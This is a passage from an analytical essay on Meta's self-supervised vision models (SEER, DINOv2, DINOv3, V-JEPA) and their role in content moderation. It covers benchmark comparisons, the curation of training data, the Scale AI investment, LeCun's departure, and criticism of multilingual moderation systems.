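The three smaller networks give the fairest comparison because they have the same design. Pretraining on unlabelled photos added 2.0 percentage points and pretraining on hashtags added 3.0, so self-supervision achieved about two thirds of the gain from hashtags. The largest hashtag network beat the largest SEER by 1.2 points with fewer parameters, but their designs differed.

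The gap was much wider with the pretrained networks frozen, when hashtag pretraining gave 81.6% on ImageNet and SEER's only about 65%. Goyal and colleagues were not surprised, because the hashtag photos covered the same concepts as ImageNet's categories, whereas SEER needed full fine-tuning to adapt to them. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hashtags from the effect of choosing photos that resembled the test. They also did not report the hashtag networks' results on scenes or species, where matching ImageNet would probably have helped less.

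The frozen result has some practical importance because one image embedding can serve many classifiers with little extra computation only if it is useful without fine-tuning. Using a separate fine-tuned copy of a billion-parameter network for each task takes much more computation. In Engadget's *Facebook taught a computer vision system how to supervise its own learning*, LeCun described his aim as a "universal image understanding system". It would compute an embedding for every uploaded photo, which Facebook could use to tell whether the photo was a cat picture or terrorist propaganda. Facebook left the comparison with hashtags out of its post.

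### Learning from few labels

SEER's performance with few labels is a more relevant test of Schroepfer's argument. Fine-tuned on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128 photos per category, the largest SEER scored 77.9%, and with a hundredth, or about 13 per category, it scored 60.5%. The version with 693 million parameters scored 76.7% and 57.5%, while a network from the same family with no pretraining scored 54.5% and 12.8%. These are the paper's strongest results in favour of his argument, since pretraining made up for a large number of missing labels.

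SimCLRv2 scored higher still, with 80.1% using a tenth of ImageNet's labels and 74.9% using a hundredth, but the comparison is unequal. SimCLRv2 was pretrained on all of ImageNet's photos without their labels, while the only ImageNet photos SEER was trained on were the tenth or hundredth used for fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues wrote that this greatly favoured the rival methods.

The difference may matter less for moderation, because Facebook can pretrain a model on images from the same platforms it moderates. But images that break its rules are presumably rare in a random sample.

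### Uses in moderation

Goyal told Digital Trends (*Facebook’s new image-recognition A.I. is trained on 1 billion Instagram photos*, 2021) that Facebook could "quickly train a new model" on new data as harmful content changed. This would only partly solve the problem Schroepfer had described after the Christchurch attack, because someone would still have to label examples of what Facebook forbids. Training is also not very quick at thirty days on 512 processors, although fine-tuning an existing network takes much less work.

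Facebook was not using SEER for moderation when it announced the model. LeCun told Kahn that the company did not yet use any fully self-supervised vision system on its social networks, and that it detected hateful images and terrorist propaganda with a system trained on hashtags. He thought SEER, or software based on the same algorithms, would probably soon become the company's base vision system. In February 2022, when Meta announced a version with 10 billion parameters, Meta AI's *SEER 10B* (2022) still described SEER as "purely a research model for now." It also reported that SEER was two points better at detecting hateful memes than models pretrained on ImageNet with labels, but gave neither score.

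The company was already using self-supervised learning elsewhere. LeCun and Misra wrote that Facebook had deployed XLM-R, its model trained on untranslated text, to improve hate-speech classifiers in multiple languages on Facebook and Instagram. They gave no figures for the improvement.

On 12 March 2021 Facebook AI (2021) announced Learning from Videos, a project to learn from the sound, words and pictures in public videos. Facebook first used it to recommend Reels, Instagram's short videos. Kahn (2021) reported in *Facebook reveals A.I. that is already improving Instagram video recommendations* that the project had also reduced errors in recognising speech in videos by 20%. Flagging hate speech and incitement to violence was only a possible future use.

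### Schroepfer's post of May 2021

Schroepfer wrote about moderation again on 19 May 2021, in Meta AI's *How AI is learning to see the bigger picture* (2021). He described a system, introduced by Facebook the year before, that assessed a whole post at once. It took in images, video, text and comments in several languages, checked them against several kinds of rules, and tracked how people interacted with the post over time. Facebook had previously built thousands of narrower models. One might detect hate speech in English text and another violence in photos, and other software combined their results.

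One of Schroepfer's examples was a picture of bullets with some text. Neither the picture nor the words necessarily broke a rule, but together they suggested that someone was trying to sell ammunition, which Facebook did not allow. In another example, older software would have flagged the words in an image as possible age discrimination. The new system was less likely to do so because it also considered the text around the image. Schroepfer wrote that tests in 2020 had made Facebook significantly better at choosing which posts moderators should review first, but he gave no figure.

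He ended by writing that research breakthroughs of the past year suggested that "an extraordinary period of progress in AI is still ahead of us". He did not name the breakthroughs, and he mentioned neither SEER nor self-supervised learning. He may well have had self-supervision in mind, since he had credited it alongside multimodal learning in November 2020. But the improvement he described came from judging pictures and words together, which a model can also learn to do from labelled posts.

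## What became of the two claims, December 2021 to 2026

Schroepfer stepped down as chief technology officer in 2022 and went into climate investing. He had claimed that self-supervision would be the direction of the company's AI research and that it would help extend moderation to many languages. Both claims can be checked against what Meta did next.

### A larger SEER

In February 2022 Meta released a version of SEER with 10 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as the original. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) explained in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* that a model with a billion parameters stopped improving after about 32 million images, so they enlarged the network and kept the data set at a billion random Instagram photos. A sample of those photos came from 192 countries. Meta AI reported 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 84.2%.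 This time it published the trained model.

Much of the paper is about fairness. In one test, the researchers took a photo of a face, found the face with the most similar embedding among 24,108 others, and checked whether the two people had the same recorded gender. With a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels, the genders matched for 58.2% of women with darker skin and 91.1% of men with lighter skin. With the new SEER, the figures were 90.3% and 95.4%.

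The choice of photos seems to explain more of this than the lack of labels. When the researchers pretrained a network of the same design on ImageNet without labels, it did worse than the one trained with labels, at 50.3% for women with darker skin. A SEER network of that design, pretrained on Instagram photos, reached 78.2%. But on a test of whether networks labelled photos of people as things like "ape" or "prison", both networks pretrained without labels made few such errors, so the training method may partly explain that result.

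Goyal and colleagues also tested recognition of household objects in 54 countries. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 59.7% for low-income homes and from 77.9% to 86.6% for high-income ones. The researchers emphasised that the relative gain was more than twice as large for low-income homes, but the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 29.6 percentage points to 26.9. They asked developers not to treat any of the fairness results as validating a particular use of the model.

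The test closest to moderation was detecting hateful memes, where SEER scored 73.4 and the best network pretrained with labels scored 70.1. The score is the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50. Goyal and colleagues reported the best score that each training run reached on the 500 test memes, which probably makes all the models' scores a little too high.

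### The return to curated photos

A year later Meta's researchers stopped using random photos. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) wrote that uncurated data "typically lead to a significant drop in the quality of the features", and cited both SEER papers as examples of work that used such data. Armand Joulin and Piotr Bojanowski, who had been on the SEER teams, led the new work.

They started with 1.2 billion web images and several existing collections, including ImageNet and photos of landmarks and of particular species or products. A self-supervised network turned every image into an embedding. For each photo in a large collection, software picked the web images with the closest embeddings, usually four. For small collections, it drew from matching clusters of similar web images instead. This produced 142 million images in less than two days, without anyone labeling or inspecting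 them individually.

To measure the effect of curation, the researchers trained one network on the selected images and another on 142 million random images from the same source, for the same number of steps. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. Both teams froze the networks before testing them.

| Comparison | Test | Random images | Curated images |
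|---|---|---|---|
| Oquab and colleagues | ImageNet | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Oquab and colleagues | Plant and animal species | 76.4% | 86.4% |
| Oquab and colleagues | Types of scene | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Siméoni and colleagues | ImageNet | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Siméoni and colleagues | Plant and animal species | 70.1% | 87.0% |

In the DINOv2 comparison, curating the images helped a lot for species, modestly for ImageNet and negligibly for scenes. Random images did slightly better on one test of outlining objects. Curation therefore matters most when a task depends on things that people rarely photograph.

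The finished DINOv2 model had 1.1 billion parameters. It scored 86.5% on ImageNet when frozen, against 79.8% for the 10-billion-parameter SEER. It also narrowly beat a frozen network that Meta had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photos with hashtags, which scored 85.7%. In 2021 the frozen SEER had been about 16 points behind hashtag pretraining. Curation was only part of the reason for the improvement, since DINOv2 also used a different network design and training method. Its pretraining data also included ImageNet's own training photos, without their labels.

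DINOv3 had 6.7 billion parameters. Siméoni and colleagues grouped the Instagram images into clusters, at five levels from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 broad ones, and sampled them so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones. This left 1.689 billion images. They added images that resembled chosen collections, and a tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet photos. They reported that the frozen model matched the best models trained on captioned images at classifying whole pictures and clearly beat them at tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth. Discussing the larger SEER, they remarked that self-supervised models trained at such a scale "do not necessarily show impressive performance".

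SEER's premise was that nobody had to label or choose the photos. The DINO models are strong evidence that labelling is unnecessary, but they are also evidence that the photos do need to be chosen. Software chose them, which takes little work compared with labelling, but it relied on collections that people had assembled, much as the 2018 work relied on hashtags that researchers had chosen. Balancing the clusters depends less on such choices. That step alone raised accuracy on species from 70.1% to 81.3%, about two thirds of the total gain, although the embeddings used for the clustering came from DINOv2, which was itself trained on curated data.

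A balanced sample might help with moderation, because harmful images are rare in a random sample. But Instagram had already moderated the images in its pool, so much of the material a moderation model must recognise would have been removed before the sampling began.

### Predicting video

Meta's researchers also returned to self-supervised learning from video, which LeCun had said in 2019 did not yet work well. Their approach, V-JEPA, predicts embeddings instead of pixels. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first version, which learned from about two million videos and did well with few labelled examples. Assran, Bardes and colleagues introduced its successor in *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

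In training, a program hides patches of a video. An encoder turns the visible patches into embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to estimate the embeddings of the hidden patches. The correct answers come from a copy of the encoder that processes the whole video. For a set M of hidden patches, training minimises

L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − tᵢ‖₁

where pᵢ is the predicted embedding of patch i, tᵢ is the one from the copy, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. If a prediction were (0.2, 0.7) and the target (0.5, 0.6), for example, the penalty for that patch would be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Like SwAV, this method has to avoid collapse, so training never adjusts the copy directly. The copy's parameters are a slowly moving average of the encoder's.

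Predicting embeddings helps because they can omit unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, while keeping the path of a moving object.

Assran and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. They then froze it and trained a small classifier on labelled kitchen videos to predict what a person would do one second later. The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Nothing in SEER's tests came as close to LeCun and Misra's hypothesis that a machine could acquire common sense by watching. After further training on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, a version of the model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no data from. This skill is narrow, but it involves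 anticipating the effects of actions.

The researchers also curated some of the videos, selecting YouTube scenes that resembled those in four existing data sets. In a separate comparison, training on the selected scenes gave an average accuracy 1.4 points higher than training on unselected ones. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) replaced ImageNet's million photos in the training data with DINOv2's 142 million curated ones. Together with a larger network and changes to the training method, this raised the score on the kitchen test to 40.8%.

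### Language models and Scale AI

The largest success of self-supervision in these years was in text. Large language models, such as Meta's Llama and those behind ChatGPT, first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. A model trained only this way continues a text plausibly, but it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on answers people have written and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

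A common way to use these judgements is to train a second model to give each answer a score, r. This model estimates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Schroepfer described the same order in 2019, with raw data first and a smaller amount of human input afterwards. The human input has become harder to produce, because judging an answer about medicine or programming takes more skill than labelling a photo of a cat.

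In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for a 49% stake (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Scale had begun by hiring people to draw boxes around pedestrians in street photos, and later supplied annotators to the developers of language models. Meta said the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models" (RTÉ, *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake*).

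Meta's investment in Scale AI is good evidence that the company still needed human labour to make its models useful. This does not contradict Schroepfer, who had expected fine-tuning to go on using labels. The price is a poor measure of how much Meta valued labels, because the deal also brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to work on "superintelligence", and nobody outside the company can say how much of the price was for him. The stake carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

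### The reorganisation and LeCun's departure

At the end of June 2025 Zuckerberg put all the company's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. According to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), the teams included FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had founded. In August the company divided the organisation into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs. Fortune (2025) listed FAIR among the teams affected. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that the new TBD Lab, which works on large language models, lost no jobs.

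On 19 November LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. He wrote that he was creating a company "to continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence research program" he had pursued there (Channels TV, 2025). Smith (2025) wrote that it aimed to build "world models", systems that understand physics and have a lasting memory. V-JEPA 2 is an early attempt at a world model.

Meta kept using self-supervised learning, but the company and LeCun disagreed about what models should learn to predict. He had said that language models could reason and plan only superficially, if at all, and he wanted machines to learn from video. Meta invested in language models, whose pretraining is self-supervised. The cuts and LeCun's departure suggest that long-term research on vision had lost priority, but they are weak evidence of whether Schroepfer was right about raw data.

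Meta continued the older kind of research less prominently. FAIR released V-JEPA 2.1 in March 2026, with LeCun still among its authors, and in July Meta promoted the use of its vision models in assistive robots at the University of Pittsburgh. But the company's main releases were Muse Spark, a model that reasons over text and images, in April, and a version that carries out tasks with software tools, which Meta AI announced in July in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Dawn Song, the new head of AI research, wanted agents that were "economically valuable".

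### Few-Shot Learner and its critics

Meta applied the second claim, about languages, most directly in December 2021, shortly before Schroepfer stepped down. It announced Few-Shot Learner, a moderation system that worked on text in more than 100 languages and on images. Meta trained the system first on billions of general examples of language, then on posts that people had labelled under Meta's rules over several years, and finally on short descriptions of a new rule. Engineers could then apply it to a new kind of harmful post with few or no labelled examples, which Meta said took weeks instead of months.

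This was close to what Schroepfer had wanted after Christchurch. But the middle stage still depended on years of labelling, and most of what moderators label is in widely used languages. A system can also accept posts in 100 languages without being accurate in all of them.

Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, made a more general objection in *Lost in Translation* (2023). They argued that multilingual models learn mostly from English and fill gaps in other languages with English associations that may not apply. For example, a model may connect the word for "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word, *uso*, can be an insult. They added that much of the text available in small languages is poor machine translation.

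The objection fits what Facebook's researchers had reported about XLM-R, which was trained on about 3,000 times as much English text as Oromo. The evidence for transfer is also limited because the XNLI test consists of English sentences translated into other languages, so a model can do well on it even if it cannot recognize insults that exist only in Swahili. But the objection does not show that transfer is useless, since XLM-R's accuracy in Swahili was far above chance and a classifier with some wrong associations may still be better than none.

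*HateDay*, a 2025 study by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, tested publicly available hate-speech detectors on a random sample of tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022 and labeled by people. The detectors did much worse on this more realistic sample than on the usual academic data sets, and worst in languages from outside Europe. They often confused offensive posts with hateful ones. The study did not test Meta's own systems, which may be better, but the result supports Nicholas and Bhatia's warning about relying on standard benchmarks.

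By then Meta had narrowed its use of automated detection. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would focus automated detection on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user report before acting. Hate speech, the subject of most of Schroepfer's figures, was not on Kaplan's list. A better classifier for a neglected language would therefore find less hate speech without a user report than before, however little labelled data it needed.

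Kaplan also said that Meta had begun using large language models to give a second opinion on some posts before removing them. That May the company reported that such models were starting to outperform human reviewers in selected policy areas, and that it used them to take posts that were very likely harmless out of the review queue. Self-supervised pretraining has therefore become part of moderation at Meta, where it helps to prevent mistaken removals, a use Schroepfer had not emphasised.
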